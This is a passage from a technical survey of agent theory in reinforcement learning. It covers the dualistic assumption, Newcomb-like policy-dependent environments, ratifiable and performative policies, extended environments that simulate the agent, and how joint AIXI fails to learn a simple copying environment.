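Condition 1 corresponds to part 3 of the dualistic assumption, that the world carries out the action the policy selects. Condition 2 corresponds to part 2, and allows percepts to depend on the agent's habits as long as those habits show in its past actions. A shopkeeper satisfies condition 2 by raising prices for anyone who has bought coffee ten days in a row, because the purchases are in the history, but violates it by raising prices on the first day after reading the customer's shopping program. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according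 to how it expects the agent to choose, also violates condition 2. The environments in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) can violate it too, because their outputs may depend on the policy itself.

The result of the test depends on which policies are in the set. Two deterministic policies that begin with different actions have no later histories in common, so there is nothing to compare under condition 2. Policies that randomise share many more histories. If one presses left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, both sometimes press left, and a difference in what happens next would show that the environment responds to the policy. Someone who has watched only one agent follow one policy can't run the test, however long the record is.

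### Independent beliefs stay independent

An agent may be uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Under part 4 of the dualistic assumption these beliefs are independent, so the prior weight of a pair is a product, ω(π)w(ν). This independence survives any amount of experience. After a history, Bayes' rule makes the weight of the pair proportional to

[ ω(π) Πᵢ π(aᵢ|hᵢ) ] × [ w(ν) Πᵢ ν(eᵢ|hᵢ,aᵢ) ]

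The first bracket does not depend on the environment and the second does not depend on the policy, so the updated beliefs remain independent. A new action adds a factor only to the first bracket, so the agent's action by itself is no evidence about its environment.

Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 to each of two environments, one that returns the agent's action as the percept and one that inverts it, so that action 1 produces percept 0. The agent also gives weight 1/2 to each of two policies, one that plays 1 with probability 0.9 and one that plays 1 with probability 0.1. The agent then sees itself play 1 and receives percept 1.

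| Policy | Environment | Prior | After action 1 | After percept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1 with probability 0.9 | Copies | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Plays 1 with probability 0.9 | Inverts | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Plays 1 with probability 0.1 | Copies | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Plays 1 with probability 0.1 | Inverts | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

The action changes the agent's probabilities for its two policies from 1/2 each to 0.9 and 0.1, but each environment still has probability 1/2. The percept then reveals which environment the agent is in and doesn't change its beliefs about its policy. If the prior were correlated, for example by pairing the first policy only with copying and the second only with inverting, the action alone would have raised the probability of copying to 0.9.

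The result also relies on the history accurately recording the agent's actions, as parts 1 and 3 of the assumption require. Suppose the agent records percept 1 but not its action. The two likely explanations are that it follows the first policy and the environment copies, or that it follows the second and the environment inverts. Each of these pairs now has weight 0.45, and the other two have 0.05 each. The agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment started out independent but are now correlated, so later learning which policy it follows would change its beliefs about the environment.

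Wyeth and Hutter apply the same factorisation to a universal class. They weight each pair of a policy π and an environment ν by 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)) and add up the resulting history distributions. The sum is the product of a mixture over policies and a mixture over environments. By Kuhn's theorem, the policy mixture behaves like a single history-based policy. The environment mixture is AIXI's mixture ξ, up to a constant factor, so an agent with these beliefs predicts percepts essentially as AIXI does, even though it is also uncertain about its own policy.

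This is also why causal and evidential decision theory agree for an agent like Alexei. The probability of a percept is ξ(e|h,a) whether the agent chose the action or someone set it from outside.

### Dualism and duality

The factorisation treats the policy π and the environment ν in much the same way. Both are rules that turn a history into probabilities for the next signal, so their roles can be swapped. When two chess programs play each other, for example, each program's moves are the other's percepts, and either one can count as the agent. This symmetry is called duality, which is easily confused with dualism, the assumption that agent and environment are separate.

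*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes the symmetry between agent and environment exact. It starts with a set of actions and a set of observations, each with at least two members, and leaves out reward. An agent is any function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions, and an environment is any function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

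An agent's empowerment is its capacity to influence what it will observe, and its plasticity is the capacity of its observations to influence what it does. Abel and colleagues measure both with a version of directed information, which counts only the information that earlier signals on one side carry about later signals on the other. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, because the same formula measures both quantities with the labels swapped.

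In this example, an agent and its environment interact for ten steps with binary actions and observations, and the agent acts first. If each action is a fair coin toss and each observation copies that step's action, ten bits flow from actions to observations and none flow back. If instead each observation is a fair coin toss and the agent repeats the latest one, nine bits flow from observations to actions, because the agent takes its first action before observing anything.

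Abel and colleagues also prove that the two flows add up to the total information shared by the two sequences, and that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can therefore be in tension. In this example, two sequences of ten bits can share at most ten bits, so if an agent's actions fully determine its observations, its observations can't influence its actions.

Agents and environments are symmetric in form but can differ in other ways. In the usual theory, reward comes with the percept, and only the agent tries to maximise it. Agents and environments can also differ in how hard they are to compute. AIXI, for instance, is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it could not serve as an environment in that class.

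Duality also does not make an agent embedded. The agent and environment can swap roles only if they are separate functions that interact solely through the signals they exchange. If the environment's behavior also depended directly on the policy, the simple swap would no longer work, because the policy does not depend directly on the environment's rule.

### An agent that is also a spacetime

A result from the foundations of physics gives another version of the symmetry. *On Decision-Making Agents and Higher-Order Causal Processes* (Wilson, 2025) considers deterministic agents made up of a memory update and an output rule, as in the previous section, and combines the two into a single function w. This function takes the memory state m and the observation o and returns the next memory state and the action.

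Physicists have studied functions of this form as "process functions". They are the deterministic, non-quantum limit of operations that take other operations as inputs, and one of their uses is to model time loops without paradoxes. The observation depends on the action through some function f, while w, as written, would allow the action to depend on the observation. To rule out paradoxes, the definition requires that for every f and m, exactly one observation is consistent with both.

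Wilson shows that with a single input this requirement eliminates the loop. Suppose that, for the same memory state, w gave different actions in response to observations o and o′. An f that returns o for the first action and o′ for the second would make both observations consistent, which the definition forbids. The action must therefore depend only on the memory state, as it does for an ordinary agent that acts before observing.

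Deterministic agents therefore correspond one-to-one to these process functions, if we count agents as the same whenever they have identical effects in every deterministic, partially observed environment. Agents that count as the same may still differ in how they would update their memory after an action they never take in a given state. The combined description omits this off-policy behaviour, as history distributions do.

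Wilson's criterion for sameness is otherwise strict, because the memory states have to match too. Two agents that always take the same actions are different process functions if one flips a spare bit of memory at every step and the other never changes it, though they would be the same history-based policy.

The correspondence reverses the roles of agent and environment. In reinforcement learning, w is the agent and f is one step of the environment's response, whereas in physics, w is the spacetime environment and f is what an experimenter does in a laboratory inside it.

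Process functions with several inputs can describe strategies without a fixed order of who influences whom. Wilson proves that a group of agents can use these strategies with well-defined results if no agent's observation depends on another's action within the same step. It is an open question whether such strategies ever earn more reward than ordinary ones. The one-to-one correspondence covers only deterministic agents with a single input. It supports the claim that agents and environments are interchangeable in form, but not any claim about agents computed by their environment.

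### Who moves first

When agent and environment swap roles, whichever moved first now moves second, so the symmetry is cleanest if the order makes no difference. Abel and colleagues let the agent act first and call this choice "ultimately benign", but they also allow histories in which the environment moves first. Hutter's theory also has the agent act first, while other work begins with a percept.

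Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent built for one convention can be converted to the other without changing how agents compare. Their conversions map agents from the old convention to the new one and map each new environment back to an old one. One agent must do at least as well as another in the new environment exactly when it does so in the corresponding old one. A conversion that meets this requirement and some technical conditions is a weak translation if it never maps two environments to the same one. It is a strong translation if environments in which some pair of agents rank differently still differ in this way after being mapped back.

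To convert a percept-first agent into an action-first agent, the designer only needs to show it a fixed dummy percept before the start and then let it run as usual. This changes every agent's total reward by the same constant, so the rankings stay the same. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the translation is strong.

Converting in the other direction by having an action-first agent behave as if it had already taken a dummy action, say "left", can change how agents rank by expected reward. For example, suppose one agent always goes left, another always goes right, and a third tosses a coin for its first action and repeats that action forever. Before the conversion, the third agent's expected reward is halfway between those of the other two, so it differs from the first agent's whenever "always left" and "always right" earn different amounts. After the conversion, the third agent behaves as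 if its coin had come up left, so it ties with the first in every environment.

Another conversion swaps the order within each pair of signals, so that "percept, action" in the new history becomes "action, percept" in the history shown to the old agent. Alexander and Pedersen prove that this is a weak translation, but the agent must always ignore its latest percept, because the action to pair it with hasn't happened yet. They imagine a drill instructor who shouts random commands and rewards immediate obedience. The converted agent is always one command behind, however intelligent the original was. Ignoring the first percept instead keeps the agent up to date afterwards, but the agent does badly if that percept contains the key for decrypting all the others. Alexander and Pedersen also prove that this conversion can't be part of a strong translation if some percepts carry reward and others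 don't.

Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the pair-swapping translation is strong, or whether any strong translation exists from action-first to percept-first agents. If none exists, converting agents would be fundamentally harder in one direction than in the other. Abel and colleagues could still be right to treat the order as a convention, because the product of π and ν gives a history distribution in either order, and a designer who knows the order in advance can build an agent to suit it. The difficulty arises for someone who wants to run a finished agent under the other convention.

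## Environments that respond to the policy itself

Part 2 of the dualistic assumption requires percepts to depend only on the actions an agent has taken. In a policy-dependent environment, they also depend on the policy behind those actions, so the probability of a percept becomes ν_π(e|h,a), with the policy π as an extra input. For any fixed policy, this is an ordinary environment. Problems arise when an agent compares policies or tries to improve its own, because changing the policy also changes the environment.

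*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to a Newcomblike decision process. The agent has a reactive policy, and the next state and the reward depend on the current state, the action and the entire policy, including what the policy would do in other states. The process also specifies what would follow an action that the policy never takes, which a history distribution does not specify.

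### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor makes its prediction by drawing its own independent sample from the agent's policy. The opaque box is then full with probability p, whichever action the agent's own draw produces. The action values are

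Q(one) = 1,000,000p

Q(two) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

and the value of the policy is their average, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

V = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1−p)

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the agent's probability p of one-boxing. But the policy's value V rises with p, from $1,000 for an agent that always two-boxes to $1,000,000 for one that always one-boxes. The best policy always takes the action with the lower action value, so it violates the Bellman equation for optimal policies.

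The problem fails the previous section's test for policy independence. An agent with p = 0.9 finds the million after 90% of its one-boxing choices, and an agent with p = 0.1 finds it after only 10%. Both sometimes one-box, so no single environment can produce both rates. But neither agent could discover this from its own record, because each has followed only one policy.

Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the agent's action with a fixed accuracy, which an ordinary Markov decision process can represent. If the accuracy is 99%, one-boxing earns an average of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 under any policy, so an ordinary learner will one-box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code can still work out the probabilities.

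*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) models both copies and predictors with a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy and returns a policy for each part of the environment that depends on it. For the sampling predictor, this function returns the agent's policy unchanged, so the predictor is in effect a copy of the agent.

### The missing term in the policy gradient

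A policy-gradient algorithm, such as Kar and colleagues' method for learning what to remember, follows an estimate of the gradient. For a single decision with reward R, the usual estimate averages R∇log π(a) over the agent's experience. If p is the only parameter, ∇log π(a) is 1/p after one-boxing and −1/(1−p) after two-boxing. The agent takes these actions with probabilities p and 1−p, so the average is

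Q(one) − Q(two) = −1,000

The true slope of V is 999,000, so the reward falls towards $1,000 as the algorithm lowers p step by step.

The product rule shows what is missing:

∇V = Σₐ Q(a)∇π(a) + Σₐ π(a)∇Q(a)

The first sum is the usual estimate. The second is the effect of the policy on the value of each action, which is zero for a single decision in an ordinary environment. Here it is 1,000,000, because raising p makes the opaque box more likely to be full whatever the agent does. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the usual formula's assumption that only the policy depends on the parameters and everything else in the system is constant.

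Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment's rewards and transitions, tries to include this effect in the policy gradient. *Performative Policy Gradient* proves a version of the policy gradient theorem for this setting and presents the first policy-gradient algorithm designed for it. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the slope without calculating the environment's response. Their algorithm shifts the policy slightly in opposite directions, measures the value of each version in the environment it produces, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxing with probability 0.51 is worth $510,490 and one-boxing with probability 0.49 is worth $490,510. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives the correct slope, 999,000.

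This takes a lot of data, because the environment has to respond to every policy the algorithm evaluates. In Chen and Huang's bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of evaluations by about 16. Their proof that the algorithm finds the best policy requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy and the reward to include a bonus for random behaviour. The bonus must be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy, so in a very responsive environment, the policy that is best with the bonus may differ noticeably from the one that earns the most reward without it.

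### Ratifiable policies

Value-based learners, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues use an idea from philosophical decision theory to describe which policies these learners can end up with. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest action value, given that the agent follows that policy. An agent that follows a ratifiable policy and takes the resulting environment as given has no reason to deviate. In Newcomb's problem, only "always two-box" is ratifiable.

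If a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit provably must be ratifiable in every state that the agent keeps visiting, given two conditions. The learner must choose the action it estimates to be best with a probability that approaches 1, and its estimates must become accurate if the policy converges. The theorem holds because, if the limiting policy kept taking an inferior action, the learner's estimates would eventually rank another action higher and the learner would stop taking the inferior one. Q-learning meets the second condition if it tries every action infinitely often, its step sizes shrink suitably, and the environment varies continuously with the policy.

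If the agent stops exploring, its estimates for actions it no longer takes can stay wrong. In that case, Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions it still takes must be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so an agent that stopped trying two-boxing early enough could keep one-boxing forever. More exploration can therefore reduce the agent's reward.

The same kind of stopping point appears in performative reinforcement learning. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. Without the extra terms they add to the objective, this is essentially ratifiability. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy under suitable conditions, but Chen and Huang emphasise that a stable policy can be worse than the best one by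 a fixed amount. In Newcomb's problem, retraining an agent that always one-boxes, with the box assumed to be full, produces an agent that always two-boxes. The box is then empty, and retraining again does not change the policy.

Ratifiable policies can also be good ones. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has already predicted the agent's policy and gone to one of the two cities. Bell and colleagues set the reward at 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If the agent stays with probability p and Death samples the policy, the agent survives with probability 2p(1−p), so the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy. An agent with perfect memory never needs to randomise in an ordinary environment, but here it must randomise to have any chance of surviving.

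Two other examples are games against an opponent who follows the agent's own policy. In a coordination game, the agent earns 2 if both players choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a draw 0, and a loss −10. The expected rewards below follow from these definitions.

| Problem | Best policy | Reward | Ratifiable policies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
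| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box | 1,000,000 | Always two-box | 1,000 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | Each city half the time | 5 |
| Coordination game | Always a | 2 | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 2/3 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move | 0 | Each move a third of the time | −3 |

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one available. An agent that always plays rock draws every round, but once it has learned this, it expects paper to do better.

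### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that every Newcomblike decision process that varies continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy. A learner may still be unable to reach it. An ε-greedy agent, for example, picks the action with the highest estimated value except for a small probability ε of trying something else. It can't choose between two cities with equal probability, so it never converges in Death in Damascus. It favours one city until that city's estimated value falls, then switches to the other. Spending half its time in each city over the long run doesn't help the agent avoid Death, because Death responds to its current policy and is nearly always in the city it currently favours.

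A softmax agent can mix its actions more evenly. It gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly the probabilities depend on the estimates. At high temperatures the agent acts almost at random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested such agents in a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The temperature after n steps was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. The agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. For each value of α tested, Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps, increasing the number to 510,000 on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate had a kink.

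Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly isn't always enough to make its policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action "Repellor Problem" in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. When the agent's policy is near this one, its updates on average move it further away. They prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the agent keeps exploring, uses the same step size for every action and lets its temperature fall to zero.

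They only conjecture that softmax agents with slow cooling don't converge in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Five simulated runs support this, and in five more runs an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 switched between moves at longer and longer intervals. Failing to converge is an advantage in this game. While the ε-greedy agent favours one move, its expected reward is about −0.09 a round, compared with −3 for the policy it would have to converge to.

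### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, by Samuel Alexander and colleagues, lets the environment depend on the agent more broadly. An extended environment is a function μ(π,h) that takes the agent π and the history h and returns the next percept. It can simulate the agent on any history, including one the agent would never produce. The formal definition is deterministic, but the accompanying software also permits randomness.

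In an environment called Ignore Rewards, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its latest action is the one it would have taken had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. An agent that works this out and starts ignoring its rewards has a problem, because its decision to ignore them depends on those rewards.

In Tempting Button, the agent goes through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other rooms, the agent's action has no effect. The environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and the reward is −1 if the agent would have pushed it and 1 if not. Pushing is better in every room with a button, but an agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per room, while one that never pushes averages 0.5.

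Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in Tempting Button for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.449, DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) −0.467, and the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO −0.498 and −0.242. An agent that chose at random, with equal probability, whether to push the button would average 0, so all four did worse than chance.

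The proposed measure of self-reflection adapts the universal intelligence measure that AIXI maximises. It adds up an agent's total reward in every computable extended environment whose totals always stay between −1 and 1, giving simpler environments more weight, as the original measure does. Two agents that act identically on every history they can produce have the same ordinary intelligence score, but their self-reflection scores can differ because an extended environment can reward an agent for what it would do immediately after an action it never takes.

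Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to examine itself to do well on average across these environments. This is plausible, but they don't prove it, and a high score in one environment is weak evidence of self-examination. For example, a program that never pushes anything gets the best possible result in Tempting Button without any knowledge of itself. Like its predecessor, the measure also depends on the choice of reference computer.

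They also tested a modification called the reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. The agent's real history always passes the check, so the modification changes nothing in an ordinary environment.

In Ignore Rewards, however, the simulated agent sees the real agent's actions alongside rewards of zero. Eventually one of those actions differs from what the agent would have done with zero rewards, and from then on the simulated agent only repeats its first action. This makes the real agent's task much easier, since the environment rewards that one action and punishes all others. The experiment combined CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with Ignore Rewards and, separately, with a second extended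 environment that rewarded the agent for acting as if its learning rate were half as large. DQN and PPO ran for 10,000 episodes in each combination, with ten random seeds. Alexander and colleagues report that the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations, but they show the improvement only as learning curves and don't quantify it. The modified agent does better by making its hypothetical behaviour simple, and it doesn't need to understand how the environment uses that behaviour.

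### Choosing the whole policy first

A general way to turn a policy-dependent environment back into an ordinary one is to have the agent choose a policy π as its first action and have a machine with no choices of its own carry it out. The choice of π is then part of the history, so percepts can depend on it without violating part 2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would compare $1,000,000 for "always one-box" with $1,000 for "always two-box" and choose the first. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work usually finds that learners that assign values to policies instead of actions converge to the best policy they consider.

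*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that works this way. It scores a finite grid of policies by their worst-case expected reward, picks the best and samples an action from it. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. The predictor in effect samples an action from the policy and reports it correctly with probability α. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its expected reward therefore has slope 10(2α−1) − 1 in p, which is positive if α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent maximising ordinary expected reward over the same policies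 would have made the same choices.

The repair takes far more computation when there is more than one decision. With two actions, two percepts and five steps, an agent that plans with the Bellman equation compares two actions after each of 341 histories. A deterministic policy specifies an action for each of the 31 sequences of percepts the agent might have seen, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. With ten steps, there are about 10³⁰⁸ policies. If the environment can also respond to what the agent would do after histories it never reaches, as extended environments can, even the five-step problem has 2³⁴¹ policies. The Bellman equation keeps planning manageable by letting the agent improve one decision at a time, but in a policy-dependent environment each decision may affect the percepts after other histories.

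The agent's policy is also no longer guaranteed to be best at every step. When the agent reaches the boxes, following its chosen policy means leaving $1,000 behind. The best policy can also depend on how often different situations arise. In Tempting Button, never pushing is best because only a quarter of the rooms have a button. If more than half did, always pushing would be best, although the consequences of pushing in any given room would be the same.

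Philosophers have debated whether accepting this is rational. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based causal decision theory. It evaluates an option by the effects of setting the agent's policy, which influences both the agent's action and the predictor's forecast. One objection is that agents choose actions and can't choose what kind of agent to be. Barnett replies that anyone free to choose an action in every problem is in effect choosing a policy, since a policy is a list of such choices.

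Another objection concerns agents that haven't followed the best policy so far. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550, but people who preregistered last year get $100 off. The best plan is to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Someone who can't remember whether she preregistered should join only if the probability that she did is at least 1/2. If she joins regardless, because that is the second half of the best plan, she could lose $50. Barnett argues that a careful version of the theory gives the right answer. But he accepts that his agent sometimes ignores what it has observed, and considers this a virtue when it needs to give others reliable assurances.

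### Do real environments read policies?

Wyeth separates theories of action, policy and agents. A theory of action is about which action is best, and treats the decision maker as separate from the world. A theory of policy is about which decision rule is best when the world may have access to the rule. A theory of agents is about which agent would be best to build, so it must also account for hardware limits. Wyeth doubts that theories of policy have much practical use. He knows of no industrial applications, and he expects them to outperform theories of action only in a narrow range of problems, mostly involving simple programs that someone can copy exactly. He also finds it odd to assume that the environment has access to an agent's policy but not to the program that computes it.

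Bell and colleagues think that policy dependence is common wherever AI systems deal with people or with each other, although they expect most environments to be only partly policy-dependent. Their main example is self-driving cars. Human drivers who know that these cars avoid risks may cut them off, and some have reportedly bullied them. Users of recommendation systems also anticipate the system's policy, for instance by skipping a cat video so that they aren't shown many more.

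Some of these cases need only a history-based model. Drivers who have only watched how the cars behave are responding to actions in the history, like the shopkeeper who raises prices for a regular customer. The policy itself matters if people have read about the car's software or tested a copy of it. It also matters in practice if the learner's history is too short. Bell and colleagues imagine a trial in which a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, while other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The trial would measure the difference between the two action values, as the usual policy gradient does in Newcomb's problem. Even if careful driving did better, the trial might not show how other drivers would treat a car known to be careful every day.

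## Predicting actions and percepts with one distribution

An agent can drop part 4 of the dualistic assumption, that its beliefs about policy and environment are independent, by placing its prior on whole histories. Each hypothesis is then a universe λ, and the prior can favour some combinations of policy and environment over others.

### A prior that ties policy to environment

The copying and inverting environments from the earlier example can each be paired with one policy to form a universe. The agent plays 1 with probability 0.9 in the copying universe and with probability 0.1 in the inverting universe. If each universe starts with weight 1/2, an agent that sees itself play 1 raises the weight of the copying universe to 0.9 before it receives any percept.

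If the agent plays 0 instead, the probability of the inverting universe rises to 0.9. Copying a 1 and inverting a 0 both produce percept 1, so the agent expects percept 1 with probability 0.9 whichever action it takes. With independent beliefs, it would expect percept 1 with probability 0.5 in both cases.

Meulemans and colleagues write the general rule as two updates per step. If ρ is the weighted average of all the universes, then

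w(λ|ha) = w(λ|h) λ(a|h)/ρ(a|h)

w(λ|hae) = w(λ|ha) λ(e|h,a)/ρ(e|h,a)

AIXI has no counterpart to the first line. An agent that uses it predicts the next percept with weights that already take its latest action into account:

ρ(e|h,a) = Σ w(λ|ha) λ(e|h,a), summed over every universe

This is evidential reasoning, because the action itself counts as evidence. A causal reasoner would keep the weights w(λ|h) from before the action.

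The difference between evidential and causal reasoning is clearest when actions have no effects. Meulemans and colleagues give an example with two possible universes. If we set its error probability to 0.1, the action and the percept are each 0 with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other, and they are independent within each universe. Starting from equal weights on the two universes, an evidential reasoner expects percept 0 with probability 0.82 after taking action 0 and 0.18 after taking action 1. A causal reasoner expects percept 0 with probability 0.5 after either action.

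An ordinary agent can imitate the evidential one by believing with certainty in a single environment whose percept probabilities are ρ(e|h,a). Meulemans and colleagues point out that the two agents would then choose the same actions if they only maximise expected reward. Their actions could differ if they explore to reduce their uncertainty, because the imitator has only one hypothesis and so has no uncertainty to reduce.

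### When an action is good evidence

Treating actions as evidence makes sense when something links the agent's choice to the rest of the world. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Meulemans and colleagues consider a prior that gives weight α to both players having the same deterministic policy and otherwise treats their policies as independent. In a single round, an evidential reasoner expects to earn 2α − 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so it cooperates if α is above 1/2. A causal reasoner expects to earn 1 less by cooperating, whatever α is, so it defects.

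*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how the same reasoning can lead to "delusions", in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. They arise when a hidden factor influences both actions and percepts in the agent's model.

The example with ineffective actions shows how this can happen if it repeats at every step. Suppose percept 0 brings a reward but arrives only one time in ten, and the agent cares only about the next reward. The agent always chooses action 0, because that choice is evidence that percept 0 will follow. Each action multiplies the odds of the "mostly 0" universe by 9. Nine percepts in ten divide the odds by 9, and the tenth multiplies them by 9. Over ten typical steps, the actions contribute a factor of 9¹⁰ and the percepts a factor of 9⁻⁸, so the odds grow 81-fold and the agent becomes ever more confident that rewards are common, even though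 it rarely receives one.

The delusion arises because neither universe combines frequent 0 actions with rare 0 percepts. Adding a universe where the action is 0 with probability 0.9 and the percept is 0 with probability 0.1 would remove it. The agent couldn't distinguish this universe from the "mostly 0" one by its actions, so it would have to use its percepts. A richer class of hypotheses therefore makes it safer for an agent to learn from its own actions, which is a reason to try the richest class available.

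### Building joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI by applying Solomonoff's universal prediction to actions and percepts together. They start with a list λ₁, λ₂, … of all lower semicomputable semimeasures over the combined sequence and give each a positive weight, for example wᵢ = 1/(i(i+1)). The universal distribution is their weighted sum:

M(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ λᵢ(h)

Up to a constant factor, M(h) is the probability that a universal computer given coin tosses as input prints a sequence that begins with h. The computer makes no distinction between actions and percepts, so a single program can generate both.

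M is a history distribution, but an agent needs an environment in which to plan. Wyeth and Hutter obtain one by applying their map env:

env(M)(e|h,a) = M(hae)/M(ha)

The division always works because M gives every finite history a positive probability. Expanding the ratio shows what the agent believes:

env(M)(e|h,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(ha) λᵢ(e|h,a), where wᵢ(ha) = wᵢ λᵢ(ha)/M(ha)

The factor λᵢ(ha) includes the probability of every action the agent has taken, including the latest. A program that predicts these actions well therefore also gains weight as a theory of the environment, as the copying universe did after the agent played 1. Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does and follows the optimal policy in env(M).

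There is good reason to expect this to work. Wyeth and Hutter combine independent beliefs about policy and environment into one mixture over history distributions, and this mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. It is therefore on the list with some weight c, so M assigns every history at least c times the probability that the mixture does. This relation, called domination, limits how much worse M's predictions can be than the mixture's. If c is 1/1,000, M's total log loss is at most about ten bits higher than the mixture's, however long the history gets.

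However, the limit applies to actions and percepts together, so M could predict the percepts badly and still stay within the limit by predicting the actions well. Solomonoff's convergence theorem would rule this out in the long run if a computable distribution generated the whole history, but joint AIXI's actions need not come from such a distribution. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

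### Failing to learn to copy

The test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and gives no observations, only a reward equal to the latest action. AIXI's mixture ξ learns to predict this reward whatever actions are taken. The mixture includes this environment, which gives the correct rewards probability 1, with some weight c > 0. The product of the probabilities that ξ gives to the correct rewards therefore never falls below c, which is possible only if those probabilities approach 1.

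Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the corresponding product for env(M) falls to zero. The proof comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), in which Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied whether Solomonoff's method can find a simple pattern inside an otherwise patternless sequence. They were motivated by classification, where labels may depend on images in a simple way even if no computable rule generates the images.

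The failure comes from programs that stop producing output. For any number n, a program can build a string z one bit at a time while approximating M from below. As soon as the approximation shows that M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the program extends z with the other bit. Each extension leaves behind a branch with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ extensions. After the last one, M(z0) and M(z1) add up to at most 2¹⁻ⁿ.

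But M(z) is much larger than that, because the procedure can generate z from n alone, and n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, M(z) is at least about 2⁻¹³, while the values of M for its two continuations sum to at most 2⁻⁹⁹. Nearly all of M(z) comes from programs that print z and then nothing more, including the procedure itself, which keeps running but never meets its condition for adding another bit.

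Lattimore and colleagues chain together such strings, each extreme enough to outweigh the effect of those before it. Along the resulting infinite sequence, M's probability that the sequence is about to end repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1.

They then double every bit. In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, the first copy is an action and the second is the reward. Any program that prints the first n bits of the original sequence and then gets stuck can be turned into one that prints the doubled sequence up to the nth action and gets stuck before the reward. This adds only a fixed number of bits to the program. So M repeatedly gives at least some fixed probability to the history ending before the next reward, and at those points the correct reward can't have probability close to 1. If that probability is at most 0.9 on fifty occasions, the product of the reward probabilities is below 0.006.

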